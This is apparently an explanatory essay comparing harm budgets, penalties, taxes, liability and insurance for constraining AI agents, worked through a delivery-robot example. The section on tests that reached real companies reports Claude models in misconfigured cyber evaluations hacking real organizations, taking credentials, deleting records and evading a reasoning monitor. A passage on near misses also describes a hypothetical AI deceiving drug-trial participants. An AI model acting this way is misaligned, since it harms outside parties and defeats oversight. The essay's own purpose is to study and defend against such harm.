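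Suppose a robot could take any of three shortcuts. The first would gain the operator 7 and do 6 units of harm, and the other two would each gain 5 and do 5 units of harm. With a harm budget of 10, the best choice is the last two, for a gain of 10. A robot that starts with the shortcut offering the most gain per unit of harm takes the first one, earns 7 and has no room for another. A fixed penalty per unit of harm can't single out the best choice either. If the penalty is below 1, the robot takes all three shortcuts and does 16 units of harm, and if it is between 1 and about 1.17, the robot takes only the first. With a long list of shortcuts, finding the best combination can take impractically long.

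The problem is manageable when harm has few possible values. If harm comes in whole units and the budget is 10, the agent has to distinguish only eleven running totals. McMahan and Zhu also give efficient methods for more general cases. These methods require conditions on how much harm one step can do, and they may exceed the budget by a small margin that the designer chooses. With two separate limits, such as one on injuries and one on property damage, even finding a policy that meets both can be NP-hard.

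They also prove that the best return can jump when the budget changes slightly. For the robot that can only drive carefully or fast, the best return is 10 under any per-episode budget below 10, and it rises to 16 when the budget reaches 10. The budget's shadow price is therefore zero almost everywhere, even though loosening the budget to 10 would raise the return by 6. A designer could not use that price to work out how much return the operator loses because of the limit.

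Under a per-episode budget of 4, this robot must always drive carefully, so the operator earns 2.4 less than with the random mixture that an expected budget of 4 allows. But the robot no longer needs to randomize. McMahan and Zhu show that at least one of the best policies under a per-episode budget is always deterministic.

McMahan and Zhu show that a policy trained with a smaller budget for expected harm can still exceed the per-episode limit by any amount, and that a budget small enough to prevent this can eliminate nearly all of the return.

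### Random surroundings and impossible starts

A limit guaranteed to hold in every episode depends on the worst outcome that could happen, however unlikely. Castellano and colleagues calculate the smallest budget guaranteed to suffice from each situation. They work backwards, taking the worst possible result of each action and assuming that the agent acts as carefully as possible afterwards. The agent must not take an action that needs more budget than it has. If every action needs more than that, the limit was impossible to guarantee from the start.

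For a delivery robot, many starts may be impossible in this sense. Someone could step in front of it on any street, so the smallest certain budget may be far above 4 even where average harm is close to zero. The robot can then guarantee a budget of 4 only by staying parked. If the operator wants it to move, the designer must accept a chance constraint or a tail-average budget and tell outsiders that the limit isn't certain.

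*Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) shows that randomness can weaken the guarantee. Its method learns from past data and allows only actions whose lowest expected future harm is within the remaining budget. Subtracting each unit of harm from the budget works in a deterministic environment, but in a random one the agent can take an allowed action and then be unable to stay within what remains.

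Suppose the robot has 4 units left and can turn into a street that is crowded half the time. Even careful driving does 6 units of harm if the street is crowded, and none if it is empty. The expected harm is 3, so Brahmanage and Kumar's method allows the turn. To keep later choices feasible, it then replaces the exact remaining budget with a "soft" one, which becomes 7 if the street is crowded and 1 if it is empty. These still average 4, but pedestrians in the crowded street may suffer more than the 4 units of harm the robot had left. Although the method tracks a budget at every step, it only guarantees that expected harm stays within the limit. The stricter calculation by Castellano and colleagues would forbid the turn, because the worst case is 6 units of harm.

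### Budgets that start again with every episode

Even a per-episode budget that is never exceeded doesn't limit total harm over many episodes. A robot that makes 1,000 deliveries can do 4,000 units of harm without exceeding a budget of 4 in any of them. The operator could also double the allowance by splitting one long delivery into two. The designer therefore has to define an episode as carefully as the limit.

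Resetting the budget is most of a problem when damage depends on the running total. If 30 agents each send 4 requests a minute to a clinic's server that can handle 100 a minute, the server fails even though every agent keeps to its budget. Fake reviews also add up across sessions. For harm like this, the designer needs a budget on the running total, shared among the agents. The agents may have to stop working once they have used it up.

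Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, propose a more lenient method for agents that work continuously. It also adds a running total to the agent's observations, but this total rises when harm exceeds the allowed rate and falls when harm is below it. The penalty for further harm grows with the total excess, up to a maximum, and there is no penalty while the agent is under its allowance. They prove that, with high probability, the total excess grows no faster than roughly the square root of the number of steps. If the agent runs for 100 times as many steps, the bound on total excess is about 10 times as large, so the bound on excess per step is about a tenth as large.

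This guarantees the long-run average without resets. However, an agent can build up a large surplus by doing little harm for months and then do a great deal of harm in one day without penalty. Such a burst may be acceptable when the harm is a slight delay on a shared network, but it could overwhelm the clinic's server.

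## Disasters that are unmeasured, unsampled or too large to charge for

Even the strictest budget in the last section limits only the harm that the signal records, and a price charges only for that harm. Both can also fail when a disaster is too rare to happen during training, or when the loss is larger than the payer could pay.

### Harm the signal leaves out

Suppose the delivery robot's harm signal counts collisions in the square but not in a side lane, where the robot sometimes damages market traders' goods. The lane is a slightly worse shortcut than the square. With h units of harm in the square and g in the lane, the operator's return is 10h + 8g − (h + g)²/2. Damage to outsiders follows the usual curve for the total harm, h + g.

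| Instrument | Recorded harm | Unrecorded harm | Operator's return | Damage to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 50 | 65 |
| Budget of 4 | 4 | 4 | 40 | 48 |
| Price of 6 | 0 | 8 | 32 | 48 |

Without the lane, either instrument would reduce damage to 20. With it, the price moves more harm into the lane, where it isn't measured, than the budget does, because any price above 2 makes the lane the better shortcut every time. If a unit of harm in the lane is worse for outsiders than one in the square, the price therefore does more damage than the budget. The multiplier that enforces the budget settles at 2 instead of 6. This is because the robot has moved harm to the lane, but a designer could take it as a sign that avoiding harm has become easy.

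The effect can also go the other way. A robot that slows down to avoid pedestrians may damage fewer goods as well.

Weitzman points out in a footnote that prices may be at a serious disadvantage when an amount is hard to measure but a pass-or-fail test is easy to run. His example is an open-pit mine that pollutes nearby waterways. Recording how much pollutant seeps into the ground is hard or impossible, so a charge per unit won't work, but an inspector can easily check whether the mine has adopted a required technology.

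A designer may likewise be unable to count the strangers' files an agent has read, but can check whether the agent's machine is connected to the internet. A rule restricting that connection limits a means of doing harm. Like any cap on a precursor of damage, it helps only to the extent that limiting the precursor reduces the damage, and someone has to check that the rule is followed.

### Tests that reached real companies

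Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which this kind of safeguard failed. Anthropic was testing the hacking skills of its Claude models on fictional targets. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the models broke into the systems of real organizations.

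Anthropic's earlier *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives more detail on three of the cases. In four runs of one test, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared a name with the fictional target. The model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. According to the later assessment, it also deleted records.

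Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's leaked credentials to get into its database. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application before it stopped. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also broke into outside systems.

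Anthropic concluded that the models tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that they were on the real internet. The injured parties did not report the incidents either. Two of the three organizations in the first account had not noticed anything when Anthropic contacted them, and the Opus 4.6 case, from January 2026, came to light only in August.

No harm budget or price applied to these tests, but they show how a harm signal could have missed the damage. A signal based on complaints would have recorded nothing at first. A signal based on the agent's own account could also have failed. Anthropic tested one type of monitor that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of recklessness. This monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated.

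Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. This fits Weitzman's footnote, since one can check that a machine is offline without estimating what a stranger's database is worth.

The incidents were also rare. The first review found six such runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a sample of 10,000 independent runs would include none about 65% of the time. The real runs weren't independent, because four of the six came from the same test, and this makes a small sample even less reliable. Anthropic's checks before release had not indicated misalignment this severe.

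### Disasters too rare to appear in training

Suppose that every delivery has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a loss of ten million units. Expected harm from this disaster is 10 per delivery, so the correct expected charge is also 10. The chance that 100,000 training deliveries include no disaster is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^100,000 ≈ e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.90.

In about nine training runs out of ten, the average recorded loss is therefore 0. In most of the others, a single disaster makes it 100. It is never close to the true value of 10. A designer would need about 3 million deliveries for a 95% chance of seeing at least one disaster, and about 100 million to estimate the disaster rate with a standard error of a tenth of that rate.

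A fixed charge per unit of realized harm has no effect on the risk of a disaster until one happens, because the charge for zero harm is zero at any price. An adaptive multiplier has the same problem and can also weaken the protection against ordinary harm. Suppose the robot still does everyday harm as in the running example, with s at 0, and the designer sets an expected budget of 14, which allows 4 units for everyday harm and 10 for the disaster. As long as no disaster happens, recorded harm can't exceed 10, which is always under budget, so the multiplier falls to zero. Everyday harm then rises to 10, whereas a fixed price of 6 would have kept it at 4.

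If a disaster does happen, the multiplier rises too far. With 1,000 deliveries per training cycle and a step size of 0.5, one disaster raises it to about 5,000. It then falls by 7 per cycle, so the robot takes no shortcuts for roughly the next 700,000 deliveries. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) warn in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* that training with a multiplier is highly susceptible to errors in the estimate of cumulative harm, and here the estimate is almost always far off. Separate budgets for everyday harm and disasters would at least keep disasters missing from the sample from loosening the limit on everyday harm.

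### Charging for estimated risk

The designer can instead charge for the risk itself. Suppose now that only one route carries the disaster risk and that the robot does no other harm. Each delivery by that route is worth 6 more to the operator than one by a harmless alternative. If the designer subtracts 10 from the reward whenever the robot takes the risky route, the robot can learn to avoid it within a few trials, without anyone suffering a disaster.

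A budget can also apply to estimated harm. If the designer's estimate is right, a budget of 4 on expected harm lets the robot take the route in 40% of deliveries. The same budget on realized harm would let the robot take the route every time until the first disaster.

Both versions based on estimates depend on the designer's figure for the risk, but errors affect them differently.

| Estimated chance of disaster | Charge per use of the route | True expected harm under the charge | True expected harm under a budget of 4 |
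|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500,000 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 in 1 million (correct) | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 in 2 million | 5 | 10 | 8 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 | 10 | 10 |

The charge prevents all harm unless the estimate is below 60% of the true risk, when it prevents none. The budget allows some harm even when the estimate is correct, but that harm increases gradually as the estimate falls further below the true risk. For a designer who expects to be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, average harm is 5 under both.

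The agent's own optimization makes these errors more dangerous. Suppose ten routes have the same true risk, and the designer's estimate for each is equally likely to be half or double the truth. The chance that at least one estimate is too low is 99.9%, and training will steer the robot to a route whose risk is underestimated. This problem affects both budgets and prices, and it gets worse as the agent has more options.

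### Taxes before and after release

A charge for realized harm is also limited by what the payer has to lose, even if the payer understands the risk perfectly. A payer with only 1,000 units expects to pay 0.001 per delivery for a possible disaster, instead of 10. It would need at least 6 million units to lose before the charge could deter it from taking a route worth 6. It could easily pay a charge of 10 in advance.

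Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, analyze this problem for a developer deciding whether to release an AI system. In the first period, the developer can release the system to everyone or test it on a limited number of users. In the second, it can release or withdraw the system based on the test results. The harm to outsiders grows with the number of users. They cite Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to restrict access to its Claude Mythos model as a real example of such a test.

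A tax equal to all the damage that occurs leads the developer to the best decisions in both periods, provided that the developer shares society's expectations and can always pay. Suppose each license sells for 6 and has a 1% chance of causing harm of 1,000, and otherwise causes none. The expected harm is 10, more than the price, so releasing the system would be a mistake. But a developer who puts the chance at 0.3% expects to pay only 3 in tax per license and releases the system anyway.

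Limited liability causes the same mistake even when the developer's expectations are accurate. Guerreiro and colleagues model it as a rule that the tax can't exceed revenue from sales. In this example, the developer pays at most 6 per license, with 1% probability, so it expects to pay 0.06.

A tax on expected harm, collected in advance, works better at the release stage. The regulator would charge 10 per license, or 6 if revenue is only 6, and in both cases the developer would gain nothing by releasing the system. Limited liability doesn't change this result because it reduces the tax only when expected harm exceeds revenue, and in those cases society wouldn't want a release either.

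The test is harder to tax correctly. In the model, a test with µ users yields information with probability (µ/κ)^α, where κ is the smallest number of users that guarantees a result and α is less than 1. Let N be the population, and let Λ be the expected future gain per person from the information, divided by the net cost of one more test user. If the test is too risky to be worthwhile without the information, the best number of users is

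µ = κ(αΛN/κ)^(1/(1 − α)), up to a maximum of κ.

If α is one-half, a developer whose estimate of Λ is twice society's runs a test four times too large, unless the test reaches its maximum size first. An optimistic developer overestimates Λ because it expects the test to bring good news. Under limited liability, even a realistic developer tests on too many people, because once the tax takes all the revenue, another test user adds nothing to the developer's losses except its own small share of the harm. In an earlier version of the paper, Guerreiro and colleagues called taxes on expected harm effective under limited liability, but in the 2026 version they find that this is true only of the release stage.

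The regulator could correct the tax for the developer's optimism if it knew what the developer expected, but a developer who was asked would have a reason to feign pessimism, because pessimists pay less tax. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the number of test users, then deciding whether to approve the system or withdraw it. Every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as society, so each would like a larger test and tests on as many users as the limit allows. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer expects, and the limit works regardless of the developer's wealth.

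This argument for a quantity instrument depends on whose expectations are right, not on the slopes of Weitzman's curves. The model measures welfare by society's beliefs, which the regulator shares, so if those beliefs are wrong, the limit will be too. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that taxes on realized harm work well when developers know much more than regulators and the two disagree little. They also note that such taxes deter less when damage is hard to measure or trace to a particular developer.

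### How a trained agent differs from a firm

Several common features of training resemble limited liability. If the designer clips every penalty at 1,000, perhaps to keep training stable, the agent's expected penalty for the disaster is 0.001, the same as for a payer with only 1,000 to lose.

A ceiling on the multiplier is less drastic. It limits the charge per unit, but the total penalty still grows with the harm. With a ceiling of 100, a disaster of ten million units would still bring a penalty of a billion. (If the harm signal counts every collision as 1, however severe, the penalty is limited again.)

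Ending the episode after a disaster limits the penalty too. If the robot could still have earned 50 in that episode, even the worst disaster lowers its score by only 50. If the rest of the episode would have brought more penalties than rewards, the disaster raises its score. The score also excludes any harm that happens after the episode ends.

The comparison with a firm fails in other ways. A firm's liability is limited by what it owns, whereas a designer can make an agent's penalty as large as the software can handle. Even a very large penalty may not be enough, because an agent that learns by trial and error responds only to penalties it has received in training. If a disaster never occurs in training, raising its penalty from 1,000 to ten million changes nothing. Managers, by contrast, can read about a law and fear a lawsuit that no company has ever faced.

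The designer's task is easier than the regulator's in one respect. The agent is optimistic because its training record contains no disasters, and the designer doesn't have to ask what the agent expects. The designer can put a charge for estimated risk directly into the reward, and the agent can't lower that charge by pretending to be pessimistic. The designer's estimate may still be wrong.

The limits on a company's liability and on an agent's penalty can also reinforce each other, because the company decides how heavily to penalize its agents. If the company can't lose more than it owns, it has less reason to make its agents avoid disasters that would cost others far more.

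### Liability for near misses

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes making companies pay for catastrophic risk while they can still afford to. When an AI system causes modest harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for that risk.

In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives and coerces people into taking part. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected loss is $2 billion, so each participant receives another $20 million.

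Even this award may be too low. A developer pays it only after a near miss but creates the risk with every deployment of such a system. If one deployment in ten leads to a near miss, the expected payment is $200 million per deployment, a tenth of the expected loss. The award would have to be $20 billion to make up the difference, and the developer might not be able to pay that.

Weil acknowledges that punitive damages traditionally require malice or recklessness, and that courts are reluctant to award a high multiple of the compensation. In his example the multiple is already 200. Estimating the risk is also difficult, but he argues that any policy on AI risk needs such an estimate, and that a jury has the advantage of knowing how the system failed. For similar reasons he prefers liability to a tax on AI risk. The risk from a particular decision by an AI company is much harder to see in advance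 than the climate risk from a ton of carbon, which is fairly well understood.

A designer can apply the same idea in training. Suppose the robot has a near miss, such as swerving out of control without hitting anyone, once in every thousand deliveries by the risky route. A penalty of 10,000 per near miss produces the correct expected charge of 10 per delivery. In 100,000 deliveries by that route, the robot would receive this penalty about 100 times but would probably never experience the disaster. A budget could similarly limit near misses.

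Weil names two conditions under which his proposal works badly, and both apply to training as well. Catastrophes may come without smaller incidents to warn of them, and the cheapest way to avoid modest harms may do little to prevent catastrophes. The robot might learn to correct small swerves while remaining just as likely to lose control completely. The designer would then see fewer near misses and wrongly conclude that a complete loss of control had become less likely.

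### Insurance and shared liability

Weil would also require liability insurance that increases with a system's dangerous capabilities. The company would pay for the estimated risk through its premiums, starting at deployment. A company that could neither afford a policy nor raise enough capital to insure itself could not deploy the system. Guerreiro and colleagues note that major insurers have recently tried to exclude AI-related liabilities from corporate policies. If insurers won't cover a system at an affordable premium, the requirement would prevent all but the richest companies from deploying it.

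Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that when an AI company causes a disaster it can't fully pay for, the other leading AI companies pay the rest. Each company's share would depend on how risky it is, judged by such things as its computing power and its revenue from AI. Friedman models this on the state funds that pay policyholders when an insurance company fails. To show how large the damage from a disaster can be, he cites estimates of $125 billion for Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the coronavirus pandemic in the United States.

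Companies might take more risks if competitors share the bill. Friedman answers that the responsible company could be required to exhaust its own resources first, which would leave it no better off than under ordinary liability. The drawback, he says, is that the failing company might be close to an important safety advance, or its assets might go to a less careful competitor. The scheme also depends on ordinary liability law, since the other companies owe nothing unless a court first holds the responsible one liable.

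Suppose ten companies must each pay up to 1 million for harm that any of them causes, and one faces the earlier choice of a route worth 6 with a one-in-a-million chance of a ten-million loss. Its expected payment is 1 per delivery, so it gains 5 by taking the risk. The other nine companies expect to lose 9 between them. They could pay it between 5 and 9 per delivery to stop, and everyone would be better off. If the disaster happened, outsiders would receive the full ten million instead of one million. But the disaster would become less likely only if the other companies could find out about the risk and persuade or force the first one to stop.

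## Combining a price with a ceiling and revising both

A designer can use a budget and a price together, although most of the comparisons so far have treated them as alternatives. The agent then faces a price on each unit of harm and a ceiling, which is a harm budget it must never exceed.

### A price of 6 and a ceiling of 5

Suppose each unit of the robot's harm costs outsiders 6, and harm above 5 units causes an extra loss of 60. The operator's return is the same as in the running example, where s is either +3 or −3.

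| Instrument | Harm if s = −3 | Harm if s = +3 | Average return | Average damage | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget of 4 | 4 | 4 | 32 | 24 | 8 |
| Price of 6 | 1 | 7 | 36.5 | 54 | −17.5 |
| Price of 8 | 0 | 5 | 26.25 | 15 | 11.25 |
| Price of 6, ceiling of 5 | 1 | 5 | 29.5 | 18 | 11.5 |

A price of 6 matches the everyday damage, but the robot then does enough harm to cause the disaster whenever s is +3. The best single price is 8, which prevents the disaster but leaves the robot idle when s is −3. In that case, one unit of harm would bring the operator 6.5 and cost outsiders only 6. Adding a ceiling lets the designer go back to a price of 6. Harm is then at its best level in both cases, so even a designer who knew s could not improve on 11.5.

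The combination improves on the best single price, 8, by only 0.25, because the operator gains 3.25 and outsiders lose 3. The combination is worth more in other circumstances.

| Everyday damage per unit | Distribution of s | Best budget | Best price | Price and ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | +3 or −3 | 8 | 11.25 | 11.5 |
| 4.5 | +3 or −3 | 15 | 15 | 16.6 |
| 3 | +3 or −3 | 22.5 | 18.75 | 22.75 |
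| 6 | Bell curve, standard deviation 3 | 8.2 | 4.2 | 11.1 |

When everyday damage is low, a high price wastes more of the robot's usefulness, so adding a ceiling helps more. In the earlier threshold example, which had no everyday damage, a ceiling alone beat the best price by 11.25. In the last row, where s has no known maximum, the best single price is about 10, and the robot still goes over the edge on about 5% of days. A ceiling prevents this if the designer sets it correctly and the robot obeys it.

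Pizer also found a small gain when he tested a combined policy in his climate model, with the best version only slightly better than the best tax. Under this policy, firms needed permits but could buy extra ones from the government at a fixed trigger price. The trigger price helped much more when the emissions target was badly chosen. For example, a cap at 1990 emissions did far better with a trigger price of $100 per ton of carbon than without one.

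However, a trigger price loosens the cap when harm is most profitable. If the robot could buy units beyond 5 at a price of 7, it would do 6 units whenever s is +3 and cause the disaster. Hsu describes a case in Alberta, where emitters could pay 15 Canadian dollars per ton into a technology fund instead of obtaining a permit. He suggests the programme might well be more of a tax than a limit.

### Licences with a fee and a subsidy

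*Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty* (Roberts and Spence, 1976) proposed an early way to combine a price with a ceiling. *Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control under Asymmetric Information* (Kennedy, Laplante and Whittington, 2010) describes how it works. The regulator issues a fixed number of tradable pollution licences. A firm that pollutes more than its licences allow pays a fee for each extra unit, and a firm that pollutes less receives a subsidy, smaller than the fee, for each unused licence. The licences guard against very high pollution, while the subsidy rewards firms for cutting further when that turns out to be cheap.

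The original running example, with damage of 4h + h²/4, shows why this works. Suppose the robot has licences for 4 units of harm, the fee is 7 and the subsidy is 5. If s is 0, the fourth unit is worth 6 to the operator, which is less than the fee and more than the subsidy, so harm stays at 4. If s is +3, the robot pays the fee for 2 extra units, and harm rises to 6. If s is −3, it gives up 2 units for the subsidy, and harm falls to 2. All three harm levels are optimal. With s at +3 or −3, average welfare is 15, compared with 14.25 under a price of 6 and 12 under a budget of 4.

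The price of 6 with a ceiling of 5 is an extreme version of the same scheme. Paying the robot 6 for each of its 5 licences that it leaves unused gives it the same incentive as charging it 6 per unit of harm, and a fee too high to pay on harm beyond 5 units acts as the ceiling.

Trading matters when there are several robots, because licences move to whichever robot gains most from them, so all the robots end up with the same marginal gain from harm. The fee and the subsidy are hard to choose because, according to Kennedy and colleagues, the regulator generally can't calculate the best values without knowing how avoidance costs are distributed among the actual firms.

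### A tax that follows expected damage

Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, object to comparing a flat price with a fixed limit. They point out that Weitzman's case for limits assumes a constant tax rate even when marginal damage rises. If the state can instead charge the expected damage at each level of pollution, the tax works better than the limit.

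In their proof, a benevolent dictator knows a firm's costs but not the true damage, and chooses the firm's actions to minimise the cost of avoiding pollution plus expected damage. A firm that pays a tax equal to expected damage minimises the same sum, so it makes the same choice without telling anyone its costs. A limit can't do better, because it amounts to a tax of zero up to the cap and a prohibitive tax above it, which fits most damage curves poorly.

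In the running example, the robot would pay a total of 4h + h²/4 for h units of harm. It would then do 6 units if s is +3 and 2 if s is −3. Average welfare would be 15, the same as under the licence scheme. To set this charge, the designer needs to know only the damage, while the best flat price or fixed budget also depends on the likely values of s. Kaplow (2010), in *Taxes, Permits, and Climate Change*, applies the argument to carbon and adds that a permit scheme can achieve the same result if the number of permits adjusts.

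In the example with an edge at 5, the schedule would charge 6 per unit and another 60 for going over the edge. With s at +3 or −3, the robot would behave exactly as it does under the price and ceiling. But once s reaches about +12, going over the edge is worth more than 60 to the operator even after the charge of 6 per unit, so under the schedule the robot causes the disaster. That is the right result by the standard of total welfare, but outsiders who receive no compensation would still want the ceiling to hold.

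### The case for simpler instruments

The main objection to a price schedule is that designing it takes a lot of information. Kang accepts that a flexible enough price can beat a limit, but he doubts that regulators often have the information they would need, and his worst-case analysis supports a plain ceiling.

The shape of the schedule also depends on whether the agent's gain and the damage rise together. Kaplow and Shavell assume that they don't, which seems reasonable for pollution, where a chemical's effect on the body has little to do with the cost of a filter. They say that correlation would change the best tax somewhat, but in the robot example the change is large. Suppose that, as with the faster robot earlier, marginal damage rises by 2 when s is +3 and falls by 2 when s is −3. The best levels of harm are then about 4.7 and 3.3, and to produce them the charge per unit must rise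 by 3.5 with each further unit of harm, instead of by 0.5. A schedule that steep is close to a ceiling at 4. A designer who can't tell whether an upgrade will make the robot's collisions worse doesn't know which schedule to use.

Another reply is that simple instruments are easier to check. Kang cites Glaeser and Shleifer, who argue that quantity limits make violations easier to detect. An outside auditor with a reliable record of harm can see whether an agent went over 5 units. To check a rising penalty, the auditor would also need access to the training code. Hsu argues, however, that a tax is easier to administer than a permit market, because a tax can use an existing collection system while a permit market needs many new rules. A penalty inside a training program involves neither a tax collection system nor a permit market.

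Kennedy and colleagues observe that regulators rarely if ever use the elaborate schemes in the literature, probably because the schemes are complex. Regulators do use stepped rates, which charge a higher price above a set level of pollution. The designer of an AI agent has less reason than a regulator to avoid a penalty rate that rises with harm, since it takes only a few more lines of code.

But the benefit may be modest. Kennedy and colleagues simulated two polluting firms 30,000 times and compared total social cost with the lowest achievable. On average, cost exceeded the minimum by 0.7% under a flat tax, 0.3% under a rising price schedule and 0.2% under a two-step licence scheme. The worst cases differed more, at 12.2%, 2.7% and 5.0% respectively. A designer who mainly fears bad outcomes may therefore prefer the rising schedule, even though the licence scheme did slightly better on average.

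### A penalty that steepens with accumulated harm

To give an agent a rising schedule, the designer charges each harmful step for the damage it adds to the total so far. If H is the accumulated harm and the next step adds c, the penalty for that step is

D(H + c) − D(H).

Over an episode that starts at zero, these penalties add up to D of the total harm, as Kaplow and Shavell's tax requires. With the original damage curve, the robot's penalty is 4.25 for the first unit, 5.25 for the third, 5.75 for the fourth and 7.25 for the seventh.

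As with a per-episode budget, the agent must observe its running total of harm, H. Suppose the last shortcut of an episode would bring the operator 5.5 and do one unit of harm. The agent should take it if it has done 2 units so far but not if it has done 3. If it can't observe H, it responds to an average of the two charges, much as it would to a flat price.

This is harder with a fleet, because the charge depends on what every robot has done. Kaplow and Shavell discuss the same difficulty for firms, which learn the total only after each period ends. They expect firms to become good at predicting it, just as firms already predict next week's input prices. Robots could also learn to predict the fleet's total if they train together under realistic conditions. But if they receive the total only once a day, an unusually harmful morning won't raise the charge that afternoon, and only a ceiling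 with live monitoring would stop the robots.

### Revising the price or the budget

A designer can also correct a price or a budget later. *Prices versus Quantities with Policy Updating* (Pizer and Prest, 2016) shows that this can change which instrument is better. In the simplest version of the model, the regulator sets a tax or a number of permits for one period before learning about costs and damage, then revises it for a second period with full information. Firms have this information during the first period and can foresee the revision. They can also save permits for later or borrow future ones.

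Suppose the robot's s turns out to be +3 for two months. The best level of harm is 6 units per month, but the designer has set a budget of 4 for the first month. For the second month, the designer allows 6 units plus a top-up of 2 to correct the first month's mistake. If the robot expects this, it borrows the 2 units early and does 6 units of harm each month. The designer can't correct a price of 6 this way, because the robot does 7 units in the first month whatever price it expects in the second.

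By this mechanism, tradable permits lead to the best outcome in both periods. Uncertainty about damage didn't affect Weitzman's comparison, but here it favors permits, because current permit use responds to news about damage and a fixed tax doesn't. The tax's disadvantage grows with the time between revisions. For carbon, Pizer and Prest estimate that a tax would lose $2.4 billion relative to tradable permits if governments revised it every five years, and $25.5 billion if they revised it every twenty.

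All of this assumes that revisions follow the evidence. Pizer and Prest also consider regulators who respond to lobbying or legal constraints, and so act as if marginal damage were higher or lower than it is. Let ν² be the variance of this noise and ω² the variance of u, the shift in marginal damage. In the first period, the advantage of a price over tradable permits is

Δ = (ν² − ω² − (e/c)²σ²) / (2(c + e)).

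In the running example, the price is worse by 0.75 without noise, but better by about 0.58 if noise moves the designer's estimate of marginal damage up or down by 2. Noise favours the price because firms that can trade permits over time respond to a bad revision as soon as they expect it, whereas a tax doesn't change until the revision takes effect.

American sulphur dioxide permits show both effects. From 2004, regulators planned stricter limits for 2010 because of new evidence on health, and the permit price rose years before the limits were due. From 2006 the government reconsidered its plan, and a court then struck it down. The price fell towards zero well before 2010. A tax would have missed the early improvement but prevented the collapse. Pizer and Prest leave open which instrument would have been better overall.

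### Retuning an agent after deployment

An ordinary trained agent doesn't foresee revisions, because it wasn't trained to. The table shows two months with s at +3 and the original damage curve.

| Revision | Harm, month 1 | Harm, month 2 | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget of 4, then 8; robot foresees it | 6 | 6 | 54 |
| Price of 6, then 7 | 7 | 6 | 53.25 |
| Budget of 4, then 6; no foresight | 4 | 6 | 51 |
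| Budget of 4, then 8; no foresight | 4 | 8 | 48 |

The top-up produces the ideal result if the robot has foresight but makes the result worse if it doesn't. Pizer and Prest's argument for quantities therefore applies to an agent only if the designer has trained it to expect revisions and to save or borrow parts of its harm budget between periods. Otherwise, Weitzman's comparison still determines whether a price or a quantity limit is better for the first month, and in this example the price is better.

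Many things can add noise to retuning. The operator may complain about slow deliveries, or one widely reported accident may lead the designer to double the penalty. A month without injuries may just be luck. The designer can reduce the noise by committing in advance to a rule for which measurements justify a change and how large the change may be.

Kaplow and Shavell argue that a regulator can learn about costs from how firms respond to a tax but learns nothing from a fixed limit. But a regulator can learn from a budget enforced by a multiplier, since the multiplier shows the marginal gain from harm. Kaplow and Shavell similarly argue that the state can use the market price of permits to decide whether to issue more or fewer. They also warn that firms may change their behaviour to influence the next revision. An operator who knows that next month's budget depends on this month's multiplier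 has a reason to make harm look more valuable than it is.

Correction works only if the designer can tolerate the mistakes. In the example with an edge at 5, suppose the designer starts with the safe price of 8 and tries lower ones to see whether the robot can do more useful work. Even the ideal combination would add only 0.25 per day, so one disaster would cancel at least 240 days of gains. If the disaster is irreversible, such as a death or a leaked home address, a better price afterwards does not help the people already harmed. Hsu similarly makes an exception for nearby tipping points with grave and irreversible effects, where he thinks a limit may be preferable.

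Saving harm also allows a sudden burst later, so near an edge any allowance that carries over must stay below a ceiling that doesn't.

### An order for the decisions

A designer who wants to use both instruments could make the choices in this order.

1. Decide which harms need a ceiling. These are the harms that nobody can undo and those where damage jumps at a roughly known level, such as the capacity of a clinic's server. For a leaked home address, the ceiling should be zero, and blocking the agent's access to addresses is safer than counting leaks.

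2. Set a price for the remaining harm, including harm below a ceiling. A flat price equal to expected marginal damage is a reasonable start. A rising one is worth the trouble if the designer has evidence of how fast damage rises and the agent can observe the running total. If outsiders will receive no compensation, the designer may want to set the price above expected marginal damage.

3. Define the total that each instrument applies to. The designer has to say whether it covers one episode or a longer period, and one agent or the whole fleet, and whether unused allowance carries over.

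4. Decide who may change each number. The operator profits from looser limits, so it shouldn't be able to loosen either one alone. The designer can revise the price at fixed intervals under the rule announced in advance. Anyone responsible for monitoring should be able to lower a ceiling or stop the agent at once, but raising a ceiling should require evidence about where the edge is and the approval of someone who has no share in the operator's return. If the numbers affect the agent only through training, a change also requires retraining and a new test before it protects anyone.

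5. Keep a log that the agent can't edit. It should record measured harm, running totals, near misses, and the price, ceiling and multiplier in force at each time. It should also record every change to these numbers or to the definition of harm, with the name of the person who made it and the evidence they used. If recorded harm rises while the price and the definition stay the same, the agent's gain from harm has probably increased. Without the record of changes, the designer couldn't tell this apart from the effect of an earlier revision.
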